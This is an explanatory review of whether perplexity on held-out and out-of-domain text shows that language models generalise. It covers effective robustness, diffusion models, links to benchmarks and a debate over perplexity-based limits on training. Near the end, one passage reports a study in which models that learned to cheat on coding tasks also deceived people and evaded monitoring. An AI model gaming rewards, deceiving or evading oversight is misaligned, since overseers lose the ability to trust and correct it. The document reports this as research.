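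The study has other limits. The models trained for it had at most about 420 million parameters, except for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained for only a few steps. It also included published models with up to 20 billion parameters. Training with Adam, a common optimizer, generally failed to converge, so the results exclude those runs. Some published models fell clearly off the curve for their corpus, possibly because they use the same weights to encode tokens and to predict them.

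In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether switching optimizers improves some tokens more than others. They trained models on FineWeb with six optimizers, using the same starting weights and data order, and compared the losses on thousands of small batches of held-out text. They measured how well two models' losses agree after subtracting each model's average, so two models score 1 if their losses differ by the same amount on every batch. After 2,000 training steps, every optimizer scored above 0.95 against Adam. Moderate changes to the architecture also preserved this pattern, but training on data from a different source could break it.

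This may explain the constant offset. If a better training method lowers the loss equally on every kind of passage in the corpus, it should lower the loss by the same amount on other text made up of similar passages. However, a score of 0.95 still allows a method to help noticeably more with some kinds of text. If the two sets of losses are equally spread out, the remaining differences can be about a third as large as the typical variation between batches.

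### Effective robustness

Researchers in image classification had already faced the problem of separating robustness from general improvement. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a test with different images, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on the new images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 points for the first.

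Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on the new test than its standard score would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

A study of 204 models trained to recognise objects in photographs found that most techniques meant to increase robustness helped little or not at all when the images changed in natural ways. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several such changes, and it did not always help. Some of the models trained on far more data scored up to about two percentage points above the prediction from a line fitted to ordinary models, while another scored slightly below it.

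*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) showed how regular such lines can be. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted accuracy on new images against accuracy on familiar ones, after rescaling both axes. For one pair of tests, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data from the same source moved it along the line.

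The same idea works for language models, with the signs reversed because lower loss is better. Effective robustness is the loss that the curve predicts on the other text minus the model's actual loss. The four invented models below use the earlier example's offset of 0.8 nats.

| Model | Loss on training corpus | Predicted loss on other text | Actual loss on other text | Effective robustness (nats) |
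|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Larger baseline | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| New design 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 + 0.3 = 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| New design 2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The larger baseline and the first new design both lower perplexity on the other text from 36.6 to 27.1. The larger baseline does so because it is a better model overall, not because it is especially robust. A drop in perplexity on other domains is evidence of robustness only if it is larger than the model's loss on the training corpus would predict, and only the first new design meets that condition.

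A model that leaves the curve isn't necessarily useful, however. The second new design has positive effective robustness but is worse than the baseline on both texts. In practice, Taori and colleagues found a similar result on a test of small changes between video frames. Models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, but those of one standard design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the test than the same design without such training.

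To measure effective robustness, researchers need the curve relating loss on the training corpus to loss on other text, and comparing two models doesn't provide it. Batley and Saha's new input design lowered the loss by 0.097 nats on held-out Pile text and by 0.131 nats on WikiText-103. If the two losses normally differed by a constant, the extra 0.034 nats would count as effective robustness. But if the curve were steeper, with each nat gained on the Pile bringing 1.36 nats on WikiText-103, both models would lie on it and the design would have no effective robustness. Scores for the baseline at several sizes would show how steep the curve is.

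### Exceptions

In some cases, performance on familiar data is a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Much of the difference between the hospitals' images came from how the tissue was stained and photographed.

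*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together cause models with higher accuracy on familiar data to have lower accuracy on new data. A similar effect may explain why more training sometimes failed to help Paloma's web-only models.

The sigmoid-attention experiment by Kang and colleagues is an exception among language models. Their sigmoid model was slightly worse than the softmax one on held-out OpenWebText but much better on arXiv papers. Any curve on which the two losses fall together would predict a higher arXiv loss for the sigmoid model than for the softmax one, so the sigmoid model has positive effective robustness on arXiv papers. But on tweets, its loss is about 0.11 nats higher than a constant offset would predict.

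Blending trained models may be another way to depart from the loss-to-loss curve. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) took two models trained on the same text with different optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and constructed a path of intermediate models between their weights. On the training distribution, the intermediate models' losses were slightly above the average of the two original losses. On other text, some of them did better than the original models' average. If the two losses followed a straight line, a rise on the training distribution would come with a rise on other text, so this is a sign of effective robustness. But a user would want a blend that beats the better of the two models, which is harder than beating their average. Diffusion language models may also be an exception, because they learn to predict text differently.

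## Can perplexity on other domains show that one type of model generalises better?

In 2024, Sahoo and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model, MDLM, on OpenWebText and compared it with the standard autoregressive baseline, which had the same training text and almost the same network. MDLM was clearly worse at predicting held-out OpenWebText but, unusually, better on three of the seven outside datasets. The researchers suggested that these three are farther from OpenWebText than the others, and that learning to fill in hidden tokens makes a model more robust on unfamiliar text.

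### The gaps in nats

The last column is calculated from the published perplexities. A positive number means that MDLM did worse.

| Test text | Perplexity, autoregressive | Perplexity, MDLM (upper bound) | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out OpenWebText | 17.54 | 23.21 | +0.28 |
| LM1B | 51.25 | 67.01 | +0.27 |
| WikiText | 25.75 | 32.83 | +0.24 |
| AG News | 52.09 | 61.15 | +0.16 |
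| PTB | 82.05 | 95.26 | +0.15 |
| LAMBADA | 51.28 | 47.52 | −0.08 |
| arXiv | 41.73 | 37.37 | −0.11 |
| PubMed | 49.01 | 41.89 | −0.16 |

MDLM did worse than the baseline on Wikipedia and all three news datasets, and most of these gaps were larger than its leads on the other datasets. Its average loss over the seven outside datasets is 0.07 nats higher than the baseline's, so someone who wanted one model for all seven would choose the baseline. MDLM still appears to have some effective robustness. If it trailed by the same amount on all text, it would be 0.28 nats behind everywhere, but it does better than that on every outside dataset, though only just on LM1B.

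The same table includes a second diffusion model, SEDD, from *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*. SEDD also learns to restore hidden tokens but uses a different loss, and it beat the autoregressive baseline on the same three datasets and lost on the same four. So the pattern is probably not an accident of one MDLM training run. But both comparisons use the same baseline, and if it were unusually bad at scientific papers, both diffusion models would look robust.

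It is harder to check whether the three datasets are farther from OpenWebText, because Sahoo and colleagues did not measure distance. A greater distance is plausible for the scientific papers. LM1B is the only dataset in the suite with separate evidence that web-trained models fit it badly, because a similar model trained on LM1B did far better there. Yet MDLM trails on LM1B by almost as much as on OpenWebText.

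### Why a diffusion model reports an upper bound

Sahoo and colleagues train MDLM by hiding a random share of the tokens in each window, from almost none to almost all. The network predicts the hidden tokens from the remaining ones on both sides of each gap. To write text, the model starts with every token in the window hidden and fills them in gradually, in random order.

An autoregressive model always works from left to right, so the product of its predictions is the exact probability of a passage. MDLM can arrive at the same passage by filling in its tokens in any order, and some orders give the passage a higher probability than others. Its true probability for the passage is the average over all of them. A window of 1,024 tokens has far too many orders to try, so researchers estimate the average loss instead, using random masks. The average loss is never lower than the loss of the average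 probability:

average of (−ln p) ≥ −ln (average of p)

In this invented example, a model can fill in a two-token passage in two ways.

| Order | Probability of the passage | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Right to left | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Average | 0.05 | 3.22 |

The true loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats, a perplexity of 4.5 per token. A diffusion paper would report a perplexity of 5.0, which comes from the average loss of 3.22 nats. The two would be equal if the model gave the passage the same probability in every order, so the gap between the bound and the true loss comes from the model's inconsistency across orders.

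This score counts every token, including those MDLM has to predict while nearly all the others are hidden, so access to text on both sides of a gap doesn't give it an unfair advantage.

MDLM's reported perplexity is an upper bound, so the bound can't explain its wins. On PubMed, for example, MDLM's true perplexity is at most 41.89, while the baseline's is exactly 49.01. Some of MDLM's losses might be due to the bound, since its true perplexity could be lower than the reported figure.

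Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Esoteric Language Models*, measured the slack for a version of MDLM trained and tested on LM1B in 128-token windows. They averaged the probabilities over 1,000 random orders, which gives a tighter bound. The perplexity fell from 31.78 to 26.82, a drop of 0.17 nats. An autoregressive model scored 22.83, so about half of the apparent gap was slack, but the diffusion model was still worse.

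A correction of 0.17 nats would be just enough to reverse MDLM's defeats on PTB and AG News. The correction may well be smaller in the seven-dataset suite, which uses longer windows. For a related diffusion model trained on OpenWebText, with windows of 1,024 tokens, the same method lowered the loss by 0.03 nats, though the estimated loss was still falling as the researchers added more orders. Since the slack can only make a diffusion model look worse, MDLM's three wins are more certain than its four defeats.

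### Formatting and windows

Both models had to predict the same text, so odd formatting can explain MDLM's wins only if it raises the autoregressive model's perplexity more. This is possible for the scientific papers, which are in lower case, with stray spaces and placeholders where the formulas were. An autoregressive model predicts each word only from the words before it, so its predictions may suffer more when those words look unlike its training data. MDLM would then be more robust to odd formatting, which is a narrower claim than being more robust to scientific writing.

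The other datasets give this explanation only limited support. PTB is also in lower case and full of placeholders, and MDLM had the higher perplexity there, although by a smaller margin than on WikiText or LM1B. Scoring both models on the same papers with capitals and formulas restored would show how much the formatting matters.

Document boundaries are a less likely cause. During training, an end marker separated documents, but the test text has no such markers. An autoregressive model has to recognise a new text from its first few words, whereas MDLM sometimes sees later words as well. If this mattered much, MDLM should do best on LM1B, where the text changes at every sentence, but it does worst there. A scientific paper, by contrast, typically fills several windows, so most of them contain no boundary.

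The training windows also began and ended with an end marker, unlike the test windows. This mismatch affects all seven datasets, so it doesn't obviously explain wins on only three.

In *Block Diffusion*, Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) retrained both types of model without the markers at the ends of windows, to use in experiments on generating text. They don't say whether they also tested the retrained models on the seven datasets, but their scores for both types differ slightly from the 2024 ones on every dataset, which suggests that they did. MDLM still beat the autoregressive model on LAMBADA, PubMed and arXiv.

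### Training many times on the same text

OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so both models went through it many times. Sahoo and colleagues matched the number of tokens each model had to predict. Since only about half of MDLM's tokens were hidden, it took twice as many training steps as the baseline and went through the corpus about 58 times, compared with 29 for the baseline.

Repetition could also favour MDLM because each pass over the data uses a new random mask, so the model predicts a different set of tokens from different context. The autoregressive model predicts much the same tokens from much the same preceding text each time. This advantage would come from having too little data, and it might disappear on a corpus large enough to train on only once.

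Comparing the three papers gives a partial check, because *Esoteric Language Models* used a shorter training run. Each figure is MDLM's loss minus the autoregressive model's, in nats, calculated from the published perplexities.

| Test text | Sahoo and colleagues (2024), 1 million steps | Arriola and colleagues (2025), 1 million steps | Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2026), 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
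| LM1B | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.31 |
| WikiText | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| AG News | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.25 |
| PTB | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| LAMBADA | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| arXiv | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| PubMed | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

After 250,000 steps, or roughly 15 passes through the corpus, MDLM had no advantage on LAMBADA and a much smaller one on PubMed than it had after longer training. Longer training on the same text therefore seems to account for part of its success. It doesn't account for MDLM's advantage on arXiv, which was already as large after 250,000 steps.

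The autoregressive scores in the last column need some caution. According to the caption, the models trained for 250,000 steps and the autoregressive scores come from *Block Diffusion*, but the figures published there are different and come from a longer run. The discrepancy matters little for LAMBADA and PubMed, where the autoregressive model scores almost the same in all three papers. Its arXiv perplexity ranges from 41.2 to 45.0, so the size of the gap on arXiv is less certain.

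The training budgets in *Block Diffusion* are not entirely clear either. Arriola and colleagues say every model was trained on 524 billion tokens, but they take the autoregressive model's OpenWebText score from the 2024 paper, where that model processed half as many.

The autoregressive model showed no sign of overfitting, as its perplexity on held-out OpenWebText fell from 17.90 after 250,000 steps to 17.54 after 500,000. But even the shorter run repeated the corpus many times, so none of these results shows what would happen if the models never repeated any training text. To find out, researchers could train both types of model for one pass over a very large corpus and for many passes over a small sample of it, then compare them on the same outside datasets.

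### Other models that learn by unmasking

If learning to fill in hidden tokens makes a model robust, other models that learn this way should also do well on unfamiliar text. Two newer designs combine diffusion with left-to-right prediction.

Block diffusion divides a passage into short blocks, produces the blocks from left to right, and fills in the tokens within each block by diffusion. With blocks of four tokens, it is close to an autoregressive model. Arriola and colleagues found that this version had a perplexity of 42.52 on PubMed, against 43.13 for their MDLM and 48.59 for their autoregressive model. It also had a lower perplexity than the autoregressive model on arXiv and LAMBADA.

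So a model can generate text mostly from left to right and still have the advantage on papers. However, Arriola and colleagues trained this model for 850,000 steps as an ordinary diffusion model before training it for 150,000 steps with short blocks, so the advantage may come from the earlier training.

The other design, Eso-LM, comes from *Esoteric Language Models*. It fills in a chosen share of the tokens by diffusion, in random order, and then fills in the rest from left to right. To make generation faster, it lets each token attend only to tokens filled in before it. When diffusion fills in 100% of the tokens, Eso-LM is a masked diffusion model like MDLM, except for this restriction on attention.

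Sahoo, Yang and colleagues report these perplexities for models trained for 250,000 steps. All but the autoregressive scores are upper bounds.

| Model | Held-out OpenWebText | LAMBADA | PubMed | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 17.90 | 51.69 | 49.49 | 44.98 |
| Block diffusion, 16-token blocks | 23.57 | 50.05 | 43.41 | 40.13 |
| MDLM | 25.19 | 52.06 | 46.51 | 40.21 |
| Eso-LM, 100% diffusion | 30.06 | 61.37 | 62.37 | 55.76 |
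| Eso-LM, 12.5% diffusion | 21.92 | 69.13 | 65.27 | 57.40 |

Eso-LM with 100% diffusion learned by unmasking, but it did worse than the autoregressive model on these three datasets and the other four. This is the strongest evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis. Slack in the bound is unlikely to explain the result. Eso-LM's loss on PubMed is 0.23 nats above the autoregressive model's, and its measured slack on OpenWebText was 0.03 nats. The slack could be larger on unfamiliar text, where a model's predictions may be less consistent, but it would have to be about nine times as large to account for the gap.

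The restriction on attention probably explains much of the difference between Eso-LM and MDLM. When Sahoo, Yang and colleagues let the visible tokens attend to each other in both directions, perplexity on OpenWebText fell from 30.06 to 26.21, close to MDLM's 25.19. They made this comparison on OpenWebText and LM1B, so it doesn't show whether the same change would restore the advantage on scientific papers.

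The two Eso-LM settings offer some support for the original idea. Reducing the share of diffusion from 100% to 12.5% lowers the loss on OpenWebText by 0.32 nats, but raises it by 0.12 on LAMBADA, 0.05 on PubMed and 0.03 on arXiv, the same three datasets on which MDLM did well in 2024. More unmasking seems to help on these datasets, at least within this design. But the autoregressive model, which does no unmasking, beats both settings on all three, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with the amount of unmasking.

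MDLM's advantage on scientific papers is therefore repeatable for small models trained many times on OpenWebText. Its cause is still unclear, because the models that beat the autoregressive baseline differ from it in training objective, attention and amount of computation. The result for Eso-LM suggests that the objective alone does not explain the advantage.

### Comparing one kind of diffusion model with another

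Perplexity is harder to interpret when both models' perplexities are bounds. MDLM corrupts text by hiding tokens. A uniform-state diffusion model replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary, so it has to work out which tokens are wrong as well as what they should be. The two kinds of corruption lead to different bounds, so if the uniform-state model has the higher perplexity, it may be a worse model, or its bound may just be looser.

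Some newer designs complicate the comparison further. *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that fills in hidden tokens using a numerical summary of the whole passage. The summary comes from the real text during training, but the model draws a random one during generation. A fair perplexity has to include the information needed to specify the summary. Otherwise, the model would be predicting a text after receiving a detailed description of it.

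Perplexity is also a poor measure of how well a diffusion model writes when it has to be fast. The perplexity bound corresponds to generating text in a very large number of small steps. But a main attraction of these models is that they can fill in many tokens at once, and Hu and colleagues point out that they then choose each token independently. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that picks both words at once might produce "New Angeles", even if its probabilities for each word were perfect.

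Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested how much these problems matter. They trained autoregressive models, MDLM, a uniform-state model called Duo and the 100% diffusion version of Eso-LM on SlimPajama, using the same tokenizer and a range of computing budgets. They then estimated how much more computation each diffusion model would need to match the autoregressive model's validation loss.

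| Model | Computation needed to match the autoregressive loss |
|---|---|
| MDLM, simplified training loss | 14 times |
| MDLM, standard training loss | 16 times |
| Duo | 23 times |
| Eso-LM | 32 times |

MDLM had the lowest perplexity of the three diffusion models, but it did not produce the best text at any speed. The researchers had the models write text and measured its quality by how predictable it was to Llama-2 7B. The autoregressive model wrote the best text, but slowly. Duo gave the best quality at 200 to 400 tokens per second and above 600, and Eso-LM gave the best quality between those ranges.

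Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues conclude that perplexity can mislead across diffusion families but is a useful guide within one, because its members share a bound. For example, the two versions of MDLM corrupt text in the same way and share a bound, so the improvement from 16 to 14 times reflects better training.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each type on 2.1 trillion tokens. The autoregressive model was the most accurate on all six multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks, often by a wide margin. Among the diffusion models, Duo beat MDLM on four of the six by the published figures, despite its worse perplexity.

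The models ranked differently again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after further training on 385,000 similar examples. Duo answered 65.8% correctly, the autoregressive model 62.9%, MDLM 58.8% and Eso-LM 33.4%. With 1,319 test questions, chance could explain Duo's lead over the autoregressive model, but is unlikely to explain its seven-point lead over MDLM. All four models wrote their answers one token at a time from left to right, so Duo's lead did not come from its ability to write several tokens at once.

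## Does perplexity on other domains predict how well a model performs tasks?

Among models that differ widely in size and quality, those with lower loss on ordinary text tend to have better average scores on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. This correlation is much weaker for a single task, or between two models of similar quality. It also weakens when developers improve a model by training it further on tasks, because the perplexity in these comparisons was measured before that training. Duo beat MDLM on school mathematics despite a worse perplexity, but this result is hard to interpret because the perplexities reported for these two diffusion models are different bounds. Autoregressive models allow a cleaner test because their perplexities are exact.

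### Where loss tracks task scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared the loss of about 30 public models on different kinds of text with their scores on 12 benchmarks. They matched recent web pages with tests of knowledge and common sense, Python code from GitHub with programming, and mathematical papers from arXiv with mathematics. They calculated loss per character, so differences between tokenizers mattered little. In each of the three areas, the average benchmark score rose almost linearly as the loss fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

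A correlation that strong means loss accounts for about 90% of the variation in average scores. But if the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a prediction from loss alone will still typically miss by about 3 points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to choose between two designs whose perplexities differ by a few percent, as papers on small models often do.

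Such correlations may also arise because large, recent models tend to be better at everything, so their loss on almost any sensible text will correlate with their scores on almost any sensible test. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024), Tristan Thrush, Christopher Potts and Tatsunori Hashimoto used correlations of this kind to choose training data. They took 90 models from a public leaderboard and text from tens of thousands of websites, and estimated for each site how closely the models' loss on its pages tracked their benchmark scores. They then trained new models, with 160 million parameters, on text from the sites with the strongest correlations.

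On all eight benchmarks, this method beat an established one that selects text resembling a target dataset. It also matched the best filter from the project that produced DCLM-Baseline. If loss on every site had reflected only a model's general quality, the correlations could not have guided the choice of training data. So predicting certain texts well seems to be linked more specifically to doing well on certain tests, although models of this size score poorly on many benchmarks.

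A more recent analysis covers models that developers had trained further after the initial stage of text prediction, which they call pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their developers had released them between January 2025 and July 2026 with downloadable weights, and they ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, the version that exists after pretraining, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. All the test text was newer than the models' training data. Ivanov then fitted a simple formula:

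predicted capability = a − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in that score. Ivanov used three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous), and the choice of mixture hardly changed the main result. Losses on the individual datasets within the mixtures agreed less consistently, which is a reason for caution about results on any single dataset in the seven-dataset suite, especially since several contain oddly formatted text.

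The date in the formula matters as much as the loss. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year, so if two models have equally good base models, one released a year later should score about 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%) would remain even if perplexity didn't change. Ivanov reports the 90% for loss and date together, so it doesn't show how well loss alone would predict scores.

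These results all concern averages over many tests or an index built from them. The re-analysis by Lourie and colleagues showed that the relationship between perplexity and performance is less regular on individual tasks.

### What an average over tokens leaves out

Perplexity can improve while a model gets worse at something a user needs. One reason is that a few strings in the vocabulary account for most of the loss, as Magnusson and colleagues found. A common word or a comma may be fairly easy to predict, but it occurs so often that its total contribution is large. A rare technical term hardly affects the average, even if it is very hard to predict.

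In this invented example, two models read the same medical text.

| Kind of token | Share of all tokens | Loss of model A (nats) | Loss of model B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words and punctuation | 60% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Other words | 39% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Names of drugs and diseases | 1% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| All tokens | 100% | 2.82 | 2.78 |

Model B has a lower perplexity than model A, 16.1 versus 16.8, because it is slightly better at predicting common words. But it gives the right drug or disease only about a seventh of the probability that model A does. Someone who used perplexity to choose a model for answering medical questions would therefore probably pick the worse one.

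Scoring each kind of token separately would reveal the problem in this case if the researcher knew which words mattered. Choosing the words is harder for skills such as following an argument or checking a sum, which don't correspond to any particular set of words.

Another reason is that small errors can accumulate in long answers. In a perplexity test, the model is always given the real text before each token it predicts. When it solves a problem, it continues from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. Suppose a calculation involves 50 tokens that all have to be right. A model that gets each one right with a probability of 99% will finish correctly 61% of the time, but at 97% it will succeed only 22% of the time. Yet the loss on those tokens differs by just 0.02 nats per token, and they would be a tiny part of an ordinary test corpus.

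### Compressed models that lose one skill

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's performance on two kinds of task can diverge. They studied methods for shrinking a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, including quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets some of them to zero. Developers often check the result by measuring perplexity on WikiText, since this is quick and needs no labelled examples.

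In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues applied four kinds of quantization and two kinds of pruning to Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, and compared each compressed version with the original on ten financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence about a company is positive or negative. Others required the model to find figures in a financial report and calculate with them.

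WikiText perplexity put the six versions in the same order as their average loss of performance on classification, but not on numerical questions. Of two quantization methods, GPTQ had a better perplexity than AWQ but gave worse results on all the numerical question-answering tasks. Pruning lowered accuracy on numerical questions by more than 40 percentage points. With Wanda, one of the pruning methods, the model kept much more of its ability to classify while its numerical ability largely collapsed, and a single perplexity value can't describe both outcomes.

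The format of the tasks may explain part of the difference. For most of the classification tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible labels, so it didn't have to write anything. For the numerical questions, it could write up to 2,048 tokens. The original models reached this limit on fewer than 4% of questions in most cases, while the most damaged version reached it on about 45%. Ye and colleagues found that these answers contained repetition and reasoning that had gone off track, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

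The perplexity test may also have favoured GPTQ. Five of the six methods use a small sample of text to decide how to change the weights, and in this comparison the sample came from WikiText, which also supplied the text for the perplexity test. GPTQ uses the sample to adjust the weights themselves, while AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors, so GPTQ could have gained more on WikiText than on other text. If so, a perplexity test on a different source might have ranked the two methods more accurately.

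Ye and colleagues also tried replacing the WikiText sample. Using C4 instead did not consistently improve the pruned models, but using the same amount of text from financial tasks, written in the format of the tests, restored much of the skill they had lost. General text evidently did little to protect that skill.

Compression damages a model in an unusual way, so this result doesn't show how often perplexity is misleading in ordinary comparisons between models. Ye and colleagues also cite a similar result from earlier work by Jaiswal and colleagues, in which pruning barely changed perplexity but badly hurt performance on tasks that depend on knowledge.

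### How unfamiliar are the benchmarks?

Even a strong correlation between perplexity and benchmark scores is weak evidence of generalisation if the benchmarks resemble the training text. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes on four corpora, including OpenWebText, and tested them on ten benchmarks. Accuracy tended to be higher when the word frequencies of the training corpus more closely matched those of the benchmark.

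One simple way to measure such a match is to imagine a model that knows how common each word is in the training corpus and nothing else. Its average loss on the benchmark would be

Σ (word's share of the benchmark) × (−ln of its share of the training corpus)

where the sum runs over all the words in the benchmark. The result is low if the words that are common in the benchmark are common in the corpus too. This imaginary model can't answer any questions, since it ignores word order entirely. If its loss nevertheless helps to predict the accuracy of a real model, the benchmark probably isn't very far from the training text.

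This offers another explanation for why perplexity and accuracy are correlated. A corpus that shares its vocabulary with a set of science questions is likely to contain more writing about science. A model trained on it should have lower perplexity on scientific text and know more of the answers. Both scores can improve because of what the corpus covers, even if the model is no better at handling unfamiliar material. Reid and colleagues found that models did better on domains that shared more common words with their training text, which fits this explanation.

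Similar word frequencies are probably more a sign that a corpus resembles a benchmark than the cause of the resemblance. The four corpora differ in many ways, and one that matches a benchmark's vocabulary may also match its subjects, style or question format. Familiar words don't guarantee good performance either, since the pruned models failed at financial questions made up largely of ordinary words and numbers.

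Anyone who cites benchmark accuracy as evidence of generalisation therefore has to show that the benchmark is far from the training data, just as with perplexity. The benchmark's name doesn't establish this, and neither does the fact that nobody trained the model on its questions.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

The question became one of policy in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of how capable AI models are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods used to build modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki also published losses for OpenAI's base models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that these losses cover 13 models, going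 back to GPT-3.5, and were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI models do. In the same passage, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 nats per token, a perplexity of about 2. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

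Pachocki doesn't claim to know what those capabilities will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. This is a serious limitation for a safety measure. A regulator would want to know whether a model can break into computer systems or help build a weapon, and the model's loss on held-out code doesn't show that, even if it can be used to predict the average score on a hundred benchmarks.

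#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that found a nearly constant offset between losses on different texts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss much of what makes models capable. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan also warns that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

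Kaplan supports this with OpenAI's own models. The figures below are as reported in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the reply. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic maintains.

| Model | Loss of the base model (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
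| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

The table also partly supports Pachocki. Of the two models that are not reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. The measure fails when o1 and o3 are included, because their developers had added a different kind of training. A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

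Reinforcement learning may teach a model to collect rewards in ways its developers did not intend. The same Chinese commentary cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. If a limit on pretraining made developers rely more on reinforcement learning, it could increase the kind of risk it is meant to contain.

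Pachocki had anticipated part of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that his original post lists progress outside pretraining as one of four difficulties, along with comparing developers, connecting the measure to practical evaluations, and not knowing how low the loss can go. Pachocki and Kaplan therefore disagree more about how much weight a limit should put on perplexity than about what it measures.

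#### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov's analysis gives a rough estimate that freezing perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress, if scores at a fixed perplexity rise about half as fast as frontier scores. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading closed models, particularly under a limit. The estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve their base models. If they couldn't, they would probably move researchers and computing power to later training. Progress there might then speed up, or it might slow down if further gains depend on better base models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

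A further difficulty is that OpenAI's losses and the usual capability indexes have moved at different times. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors between about four and ten, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

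According to Techkoll, METR's researchers see no matching break in either the Epoch index or METR's own. They suggest that models differ in how well they use a long written answer and in how well they predict the next token. Both indexes let models write at length, so progress in using long answers could raise scores while the loss stays flat, and slower progress in using them could hide a faster fall in loss. METR published this as a preliminary hypothesis. It fits the results from compressed financial models, where performance on long numerical answers also did not track perplexity.

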